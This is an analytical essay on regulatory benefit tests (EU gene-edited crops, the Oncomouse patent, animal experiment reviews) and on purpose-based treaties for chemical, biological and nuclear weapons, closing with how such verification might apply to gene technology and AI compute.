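The regulation divides these plants into two categories. A category 1 plant has only changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, and it is exempt from the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms. All others fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), a plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal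 substance cannot be in category 1, however small the genetic change.

The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) explains in its recitals that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and that insecticidal crops can harm pollinators. The law excludes both traits from category 1 for these reasons, which concern human, animal and ecological welfare, though a herbicide-tolerant maize may still reach the market through category 2. But category 1 status depends "solely on scientific equivalence criteria and the exclusion of certain traits", so nobody has to show that a plant is beneficial. A lettuce edited only to be a more attractive green could qualify.

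The EU offers incentives for benefit instead of requiring it. Developers of category 2 plants with promising traits, such as drought tolerance or better nutrition, can get extra advice and, for food and feed, a faster risk assessment. Increased yield also qualifies, though higher yields do not always help ecosystems. The regulation requires monitoring of the plants' effects on sustainability, which could eventually show whether the promised benefits appear.

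An official can apply a list of excluded traits much more consistently than a general standard of benefit. But the list covers only harms that legislators already know about, and only traits the breeder intends to add. The breeder declares that none of these traits is on the list, and must also supply scientific evidence linking the genetic changes to the intended traits. This evidence makes a false declaration harder, but after release a laboratory often cannot distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA.

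Norway will probably have to adopt these rules through the European Economic Area. Tage Thorstensen, who develops gene-edited lettuce at the Norwegian research institute NIBIO, expects Norway to follow soon after the EU because different rules would disrupt trade (NIBIO, *EU clears the way for CRISPR crops*). The benefit test would then no longer apply to the gene-edited plants most like ordinary ones.

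### The Oncomouse

Patent examiners have also weighed harm against benefit. In 1985 Harvard University applied to the European Patent Office for a patent on mice and other mammals with an added cancer gene. The mice develop tumours easily, so researchers can use them to study cancer and test treatments. The European Patent Convention bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would be contrary to morality, and critics argued that this ruled out a patent on an animal designed to fall ill.

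In 1990 a board of appeal told the examiners to weigh the animals' suffering and possible risks to the environment against the invention's usefulness to humanity. The examiners granted the patent in 1992, reasoning that cancer research was very valuable, that the mice might reduce the number of animals needed, and that laboratories would keep them contained. In another early case, the office decided against a patent on a mouse that the drug company Upjohn had engineered to lose its hair, because it judged that a possible remedy for baldness did not justify the suffering.

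Opponents challenged Harvard's patent, and during the dispute the office adopted a stricter rule. Examiners must now refuse a patent if a genetic modification is likely to make animals suffer without any substantial medical benefit to people or animals. The office first narrowed Harvard's claim from mammals to rodents, and in 2004 a board of appeal narrowed it to mice. All rodents with the gene would probably suffer, but the evidence of medical benefit concerned mice, and nobody had shown that using other rodents, such as squirrels, would add to that benefit.

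This test is well designed because it specifies the harm and the kind of benefit, and because, for each kind of animal that will suffer, the developer needs evidence of that benefit. Its effects are modest, though, because refusing a patent does not stop anybody from making the animal. The final decision on the Oncomouse also came 19 years after the application, when the patent had less than a year left.

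### Animal experiments

European law on animal research has a test with more practical force, because scientists may not start an experiment until they pass it. Under Directive 2010/63/EU, which covers vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, an authority must evaluate every project in advance. It checks whether the scientists could avoid using animals, use fewer or hurt them less, and classifies the expected severity. It then judges, in a harm-benefit assessment, whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' suffering and "may ultimately benefit human beings, animals or the environment".

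These are the same three groups as in the Swiss Act, but "may ultimately" is a low standard, because almost any study of a living cell might ultimately help someone. The directive also sets something like a minimum standard for animal welfare. Scientists may not cause severe suffering that is likely to last and that they cannot relieve, unless a government invokes an emergency exception.

Outright refusals appear to be rare, and authorities more often ask for changes, such as better pain relief. Refusals can still hold up in court. In 2009 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court upheld a ban on two brain experiments with rhesus macaques in Zurich, under a similar weighing rule in Swiss animal protection law. The judges gave weight to how uncertain and distant any medical benefit was.

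Two studies suggest that authorities often overestimate benefits. In *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence of Scientific Rigor* (2016), Lucile Vogt, Hanno Würbel and colleagues searched 1,277 applications to Swiss authorities for seven basic precautions against biased results, such as assigning animals to groups at random. Applicants described these precautions at rates ranging from 2.4 per cent, for a plan of the statistical analysis, to 19 per cent, for the main outcome they would measure. Some scientists may have taken precautions without mentioning them, but the authorities usually could not tell from the application whether an experiment was well designed, and a badly designed one has little benefit to set against the harm.

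*Retrospective Harm Benefit Analysis of Pre-clinical Animal Research for Six Treatment Interventions* (Pound and Nicol, 2018) compared the harm in animal studies of six treatments, including drugs for stroke and osteoporosis, with the benefits that patients eventually received. By the paper's standard, less than 7 per cent of the studies were justified. It is partly unfair to judge the original reviewers by this result, since an experiment can be worth doing and still fail, and a study showing that a drug does not work may be useful. Even so, 7 per cent is low enough to suggest that reviewers should give less weight to the benefits applicants promise.

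### Whether two committees agree

A benefit test is fair only if the result does not depend much on who applies it. In *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested whether different committees judge the same animal experiments consistently. They recruited 50 randomly chosen review committees at American universities and colleges, with 494 voting members taking part. Each committee supplied three proposals on animal behaviour it had recently reviewed. Plous and Herzog removed identifying details and sent each of the 150 proposals to a second committee.

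The two committees reached different decisions in about 79 per cent of cases. Committees could ask for changes or more information as well as approve or refuse, so some disagreements were mild. But agreement was no better than chance, even for proposals that involved pain or death.

The study is limited as evidence about benefit tests because American committees concentrate on reducing pain and do not have to carry out a formal harm-benefit assessment like the European one. The second committee tended to be harsher, perhaps because it could not question the scientists or draw on local knowledge, or perhaps because the first committee was too kind to its colleagues. Lawrence Hansen, Justin Goodman and Alka Chandna (2012) found that animal researchers made up about 67 per cent of the members of such committees at leading American institutions. Goodman and Chandna worked for an animal rights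 group, but others can easily check who sits on the committees.

No one seems to have run a comparable test of European committees. A good study would include proposals that experts had independently identified as hard to justify, and would measure how often different committees refused them. The overall rate of agreement would not be enough to show whether committees judge proposals consistently, because two committees that each approve 90 per cent of proposals at random will still agree 82 per cent of the time.

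Committees could improve agreement without adding members by scoring harm and benefit separately before discussing the result, and by publishing past decisions as examples. Myskja and Myhr think that Norwegian assessments became more predictable as the board developed its questions, but the board complained about inconsistency in 2026, which makes their view less convincing.

### How many refusals are correct

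Even a fairly accurate board will wrongly refuse many products if harmful ones are rare. Suppose developers submit 1,000 products for approval, of which 50 are harmful. If the board refuses 90 per cent of the harmful products and 10 per cent of the rest, it will refuse 45 harmful products and 95 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Approved | 5 | 855 | 860 |
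| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 refusals, or 32 per cent, are correct. A developer could object that most refusals are wrong, and the board could reply that it stops nine out of ten harmful products.

If the board approved everything, society would gain 95 good products and suffer 45 more harmful ones. The board therefore does more good than harm if an average harmful product does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as an average good product does good. Some of the 95 may be useless. If 30 are, refusing them does little harm, and the required ratio falls to about 1.4.

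An appeal could reduce the number of mistaken refusals. Suppose a second board with the same accuracy independently reviews every refusal, and a product stays off the market only if both boards refuse it. Together they would refuse about 41 harmful products and 10 others, so 81 per cent of the refusals would be correct, but about 10 harmful products would get through instead of 5. The improvement depends on the boards making different mistakes. If both rely on an application with little evidence, the second may repeat the first one's error.

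The board in this example is much better than chance. A board that refused 14 per cent of applications at random would also make 140 refusals, but only 7 would be correct. If benefit committees are as unreliable as Plous and Herzog's results suggest, adding a benefit test could make decisions worse than a safety review alone.

### Blocked products and untested benefits

The table leaves out products that nobody submits. Developers may stay away from a country if they expect a slow or unpredictable assessment, which would be a drawback of the test even if every refusal were correct. The majority of Bioteknologirådet thinks this has happened in Norway. By February 2026 the EU had approved 89 modified products for food and feed, while Norway had approved one.

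The benefit test can explain only part of that difference. Norway has not adopted the EU's regulation on modified food and feed, so companies need separate approval there even for processed products, such as oil, to which the test does not apply. Demand is also weak. Norwegian authorities gave four fish feed producers a six-year exemption to use processed material from 19 modified plants, and ended it in 2014 because none had used it. Myskja and Myhr report that the producers avoided modified ingredients because they feared losing sales of salmon, even though unmodified soy cost 7 to 10 per cent more. The only product Norway has approved is an oil for fish feed, and the board knows of no feed maker that has used it.

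Medicine offers better evidence of the drawbacks of requiring proof of benefit. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show that new drugs are effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably reducing the share that didn't work. Critics replied that the decline had started earlier and had other causes. Few people now want to abolish the requirement, probably because patients cannot easily judge whether a drug works. A drug trial also measures a specific effect, which is much easier to establish than a benefit to society.

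Defenders of benefit tests reply that the market does not test for benefit either. Sales show that buyers want a product at its price, but not that it improves their lives. They are even weaker evidence about the welfare of anyone else. Hens do not choose their cages, and the farm workers who sprayed the maize with glufosinate-ammonium did not decide whether to import it.

Myskja and Myhr also argue that the public may demand a benefit in return for a patent on a crop, because people cannot do without food and such patents can shift control over it from farmers and public institutions to a few companies. They answer the objection that benefit is too vague and subjective a standard by arguing that safety assessments require value judgements too, as does setting a speed limit, which means weighing human lives against freedom of movement. They also consider the Norwegian assessments cheap, because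 the board argues from existing information and does not require new studies. They may be right about the cost, but relying on existing information is also why the board so often lacks the evidence it needs.

Each side seems right about different products. When a product benefits only its buyers and harms nobody, as the carnations apparently do, sales are better evidence of its value than a board's opinion. But sales cannot justify known harm to someone who has no part in the purchase, so somebody has to ask what purpose the harm serves. The European rules on animal experiments and the Swiss Article 8 address harm of this kind. Norway's Act applies the benefit test to every release, including those that seem harmless.

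All of these tests require regulators to judge a product when they know least about it, which is part of the Collingridge dilemma. Myskja and Myhr describe a herbicide-tolerant soy that looks unsustainable at first because it neither reduces spraying nor raises yields. Years later, farmers growing it may have cut soil erosion and carbon emissions by ploughing less, and may have learned to spray less. Regulators could approve a product for a limited time and decide again once they have evidence from its use.

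Some existing laws partly allow for later review. Directive 2010/63/EU requires authorities to assess whether every project that used primates or caused severe suffering achieved its aims. In the Ministry of Climate and Environment's English text, section 15 lets the Norwegian government approve a release for a limited period. Section 16 lets it withdraw approval if the risk proves greater than expected, but does not mention failure to deliver a promised benefit.

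## Restricting a technology's purpose by treaty

A national benefit test restricts developers in one country, and the government that wrote it can repeal it. Restricting governments' own use of a technology usually takes a treaty, which gives other states grounds to object. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons use the general-purpose criterion, which defines a banned weapon by the purpose an agent is held for rather than by a list of agents. This is probably the closest international law comes to "only for welfare", although it excludes hostile purposes without requiring good ones.

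### The general-purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states. Article I covers germs, other biological agents and toxins (poisons that living things produce), "whatever their origin or method of production". Members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep them "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for a peaceful purpose. The Article names two such purposes, prophylactic (such as making a vaccine to prevent disease) and protective (such as testing a gas mask).

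Type and quantity are separate conditions. Doctors inject tiny amounts of botulinum toxin to relax muscles, so a clinic with a few vials can justify both the type and the quantity. An army with a thousand litres has the same type of agent, but no plausible medical use for that much. Anthrax altered to defeat a vaccine could fail the type condition even in a small flask, though its holder can still claim to be protecting people. In 2001, American officials planned to recreate a vaccine-resistant strain that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine against it.

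The second part of Article I bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use these agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It makes no exception for protective purposes. In the late 1990s the CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study how it spread its contents. The American government called the work defensive, but several lawyers argued that it broke the treaty because Article I forbids states to build such a weapon for any reason.

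The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons partly by their intended use. The definition published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) includes toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit those purposes, so a permitted purpose does not justify a stock larger than that purpose requires. The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity (such as rocket fuel), and law enforcement.

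Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical counts as toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Poisoning a neighbour's cattle would therefore be a chemical attack. The definition leaves out plants, but members of the Biological Weapons Convention interpret its Article I as covering agents that attack people, animals or plants. Neither treaty mentions protecting ecosystems.

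Because the criterion contains no list, it covers agents that nobody has invented yet. Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists when someone used one to poison a former Russian spy in England in 2018, but using it as a poison was still illegal. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had reversed a drug-discovery model so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and some unknown molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX. No list could be updated fast enough to cover them all, but making any of them as a weapon would already violate the treaty.

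The drawback of restricting a technology's purpose is that someone has to establish what the purpose is. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and the German army killed soldiers with it in 1915. A full cylinder at a waterworks looks the same whether the operator means to treat water with it or use it as a weapon. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. They could establish the purpose from where the cylinders landed, but by then it was too late to prevent the deaths.

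The purposes permitted by the Chemical Weapons Convention are also much wider than welfare. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, although soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and about 130 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether such an operation counted as law enforcement, which the treaty permits. In 2021 the treaty's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement.

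### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the criterion with lists, called schedules, that inspectors use to decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can be made into mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and was used as a weapon in the First World War.

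Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons and its relevant factories within 30 days of joining, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty. Members then report each year on plants that exceed certain thresholds, such as 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. OPCW inspectors visit the plants, compare the records with the equipment, and may take samples to check that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present. They can also inspect large plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because the operators could convert some of these to weapons production.

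An OPCW member that suspects a hidden site can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The host may cover unrelated equipment to protect trade or military secrets, but must try to satisfy the inspectors by other means. No state has requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

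By 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, under OPCW supervision. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reports that the convention now has 193 members. This is a considerable success, but mostly against weapons that governments were willing to admit to. Syria joined in 2013, gave up its declared stock and continued to use chemical weapons. Factory inspections could hardly have prevented its chlorine attacks, since chlorine isn't on any of the treaty's schedules and every large town buys it.

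### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has the same kind of criterion, but it has only a small support unit and no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange annual reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories, but only slightly more than half do. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto an investigation.

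The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it signed. The programme employed up to 65,000 people in several hundred facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed between 65 and 100 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. They did not learn the programme's full scale until scientists defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1992.

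British and American experts then visited some of the sites under an agreement with Russia. One of them, David Kelly, thought the visits had produced evidence of Soviet violations but not a full account from Russia. In 2021 the US State Department still judged that Russia had an offensive programme.

The quantities a country imports can sometimes reveal the purpose of a biological programme, as they did in Iraq. Officials told United Nations inspectors that the Al Hakam plant made animal feed, but it was Iraq's main anthrax factory. The inspectors then traced imports of growth medium, the food on which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, supposedly for hospitals that used less than 200 kg a year. That was almost 200 years' supply, and growth medium spoils in about five years. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But the inspectors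 had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and a smaller programme would not have needed such large imports.

Negotiators spent six years on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which would have included declarations, visits and investigations, until the United States rejected it in 2001. The American government argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would put security and commercial secrets at risk. In 2022 the convention's members tried again, setting up a working group mandated to develop measures "including possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025).

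Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group had formally or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of its report by the end of August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure probably makes the talks look closer to success than they are, because delegates have left some of the hardest questions until last. Any member can also block the whole report, including the parts it has accepted. Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding". Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another deep disagreement, between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that want to keep their right to refuse exports.

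Even if delegates agree on everything, the report would create another group to discuss verification, not a system of inspections. A United Nations transcript records a proposal to base that group's topics on Article I, which would cover prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and means of delivery. Delegates had accepted most of the list by the end of the August session. The final session will run from 7 to 11 December, before a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode if it fails.

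Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, points out that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many people feared, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. That seems fair, since no state now openly claims to have or want them. A ban without inspectors can still make a weapon shameful, but it produces very little evidence about secret programmes. The Soviet programme lasted for well over a decade after the treaty came into force.

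### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors try to detect whether a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material to weapons, to other nuclear explosives, or "for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, they largely avoid having to prove intent. If plutonium is missing and the state cannot account for it, they can report this without showing that anybody meant to build a bomb.

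The process starts with accounting. The state divides its nuclear plants into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and sends the figures to the IAEA. At intervals, the operator stops to measure what is there. The difference between the records and the measurement is called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

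Suppose an area starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and ends with a measured 188.5 kg. The amount unaccounted for is 200 + 50 − 60 − 188.5 = 1.5 kg. Some of it may be stuck in pipes, or a scale may be slightly wrong, so inspectors compare the 1.5 kg with the expected measurement error before raising an alarm.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor containers between measurements. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and a camera records anyone who moves one. If both are intact, inspectors don't have to remeasure all the contents.

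Inspectors then visit to check the operator's figures. They compare documents, count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They can check a random sample instead of every item. If a store has 100 canisters and the operator has emptied 10, an inspector who opens 20 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty canister.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. The IAEA sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect that this much is missing.

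| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The detection goals allow more time for materials that need more work before they can go into a bomb, which is one benefit of designing reactors for low-enriched fuel. Detection within the one-month goal for plutonium metal could still come too late, since the IAEA estimates that a state could turn the metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days. Critics also think the 8 kg threshold for plutonium is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

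Large plants pose a different difficulty because a small percentage error in measurement can amount to a lot of plutonium. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the annual error is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Operators reduce this error by taking measurements more often, and inspectors rely more on cameras and on monitoring the process. Accounting works much better for whole fuel rods because inspectors can count them.

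All of this applies to plants the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly at sites next to buildings they had been visiting for years. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that more than 140 states have brought into force. Those states must report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth to check for tiny particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away.

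Nuclear safeguards can reveal violations but cannot prevent them. In 1992, inspectors' samples did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused them further access, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection also depends on continued access. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, more than ten significant quantities. Iran then suspended cooperation, and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was.

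Still, inspectors can check purpose far better in a nuclear facility than in a vaccine factory. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states can make only with large, specialised equipment. Both materials are radioactive, so instruments can identify them, and neither multiplies. But a single bacterium that divided every half hour would, with enough food, have about 280 trillion descendants after a day, so an inspector who counts the bacteria in a freezer learns almost nothing about how many there could be two days later.

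### India's peaceful explosion

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised both countries to use what they supplied for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement defined "peaceful", and no IAEA inspectors monitored the reactor. CIRUS could produce very roughly enough plutonium for one bomb a year, and India built its own plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel.

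On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description had some basis, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both set off nuclear devices to test whether they could dig canals or release natural gas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also provides for members to share in the benefits of peaceful explosions.

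Canada had anticipated India's argument that its 1974 nuclear test was peaceful. In 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau wrote to Indira Gandhi that Canada would not consider a nuclear explosion peaceful, but she did not accept his interpretation. Examining the device could not have settled the question, because a nuclear explosive made to dig a canal could equally destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, who led the team that built the device, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb and that the test was "not all that peaceful".

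The Non-Proliferation Treaty had already dealt with this problem by forbidding its non-nuclear members to make any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. The drafters were probably right to ban the device, because an inspector can recognise a nuclear explosive more easily than a hostile purpose. The ban was possible only because nuclear explosives have almost no valuable peaceful uses. India had refused to join because the treaty lets five states keep their weapons. At the 2026 talks on biological weapons, India asked for verification to treat all members equally, which reflects a similar concern.

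Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and other exporters tightened their terms. Seven exporters met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under their 1978 guidelines, a buyer must promise not to make any nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards on what it buys, guard the material, and get consent before passing sensitive items on. The suppliers also agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1992 they decided to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states only if those states put *all* their nuclear material under safeguards.

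This is stronger than a use restriction in one company's contract, because a buyer cannot go to another supplier, but it depends on the suppliers continuing to agree. In 2008 the group exempted India from the 1992 rule, largely at the request of the United States, even though India had tested more weapons in 1998 and remained outside the treaty.

### Protecting the environment from hostile use

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping that heavier rain would wash out enemy supply routes. The Environmental Modification Convention, in force since 1978, was partly a response to this. Its members promise not to make military or other hostile use of techniques that change natural processes, including those of living things, if the effects on another member are "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

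The negotiators recorded what the treaty's three terms mean. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" means months or about a season, and "severe" means serious disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets. An effect has to meet only one of these definitions to reach the treaty's threshold. A flood that covered 20 square kilometres for a week and did little damage would fall below it, even if a hostile army had caused the flood. In 1992 the members agreed that the treaty covers the use of herbicides in war if it upsets a region's ecological balance and has effects that meet the threshold.

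The threshold is reasonably clear, since satellites can measure the affected area and it is easy to tell whether the effects lasted a season. But the treaty protects an ecosystem only when one member uses that ecosystem to attack another. During the 1990s Iraq drained most of the Mesopotamian marshes, which had covered thousands of square kilometres, after an uprising by people who lived around them. Iraq had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and ratifying it would not have protected the marshes because the victims were Iraqis.

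The convention also states that it will not hinder peaceful uses of these techniques. A government that wiped out the screwworm to protect cattle would not break the convention, whatever the effect on South American ecosystems, whereas one that released a gene drive to destroy a neighbour's pollinators probably would. The same biological change can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on whether its use is hostile, and the convention has no inspectors to establish that. A member can only ask for a committee of experts or complain to the Security Council, and none has ever done either.

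### What a welfare treaty would have to count

Even under the strongest of these treaties, inspectors do not check whether the technology serves welfare. IAEA inspectors try to establish only that nobody has taken nuclear material for a bomb, so a reactor that powers a crowded egg barn passes as easily as one that powers a hospital. A state may even remove uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine, because a submarine reactor is not an explosive.

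To enforce a treaty that restricted a technology to welfare uses, inspectors would need something they could count before harm occurred, such as a scarce material that every serious misuse requires. Without that, misuse would have to leave signs that inspectors could tell apart from those of legitimate work. They would also need to measure effects on people, animals and ecosystems, because a technology can harm all three without anyone intending it. Gene technology and AI differ in which of these conditions they meet.

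| | Nuclear material | Gene technology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Very little, since cells copy themselves | Advanced chips, for training the largest models |
| Can inspectors count the product? | Yes, within measurement error | No, because it multiplies | No, because anyone with a copy can make more |
| Sign of misuse | Missing material | Unexpected genes in the wild, if anyone looks | Seldom any before the harm |

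Gene technology is hard to monitor inside laboratories. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply sequences from dangerous germs, but only if they recognise the danger, and some laboratories can make DNA themselves. Released organisms are easier to detect. Many gene drives carry the gene for a DNA-cutting enzyme that doesn't occur naturally in insects, so a laboratory could find it in trapped mosquitoes. A treaty could require advance notice of every gene drive release and regular sampling along borders. Sampling could not show that a plant had been edited if its DNA could also have arisen through ordinary breeding.

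With AI, the best opportunity to enforce a treaty comes earlier, during training. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. A few companies make the chips, so governments could keep a register of who owns them, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check whether the snapshots match the developer's records of the run. This could expose a training run larger than the treaty allowed, if most of the relevant chips were registered. As methods improved, developers could gradually do more with fewer chips, so the limit would need regular revision.

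Inspectors can use chips to estimate the scale of AI training, but not its purpose. The same chips could train a model that designs vaccines or one that designs poisons, and often a single model can do both. After training, a developer can copy the model to a disk and run it on far fewer chips than training required. This makes a trained model hard to track, more like bacteria than plutonium.

Autonomous weapons are a clear example of this problem, since a drone that waits for a person's order and one that selects its own targets may differ only in their software. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the members of a convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on such weapons, but not to negotiate a binding treaty. The International Committee of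 the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. Inspectors would need access to the software to check either condition, and an army could change the software after an inspection.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on using AI to create biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". He has a point about enforcement, since such an agreement would cover two technologies whose products are easy to copy, and states lack a way to find a virus made for use as a weapon. But the Biological Weapons Convention already bans such a virus, whether it comes from nature or someone designs it with AI.

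For welfare in the broader sense, states might do better to measure a technology's effects. A treaty could require each member to publish surveys of native species before and after releasing a modified organism, or independent estimates of the hours of pain that a farming system causes. Other states could check some of these results remotely, because satellites can measure forests even in a country that admits no inspectors. Satellites can't monitor conditions inside a hen barn, so checking animal welfare would require the kind of on-site access that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have refused one another for fifty years.
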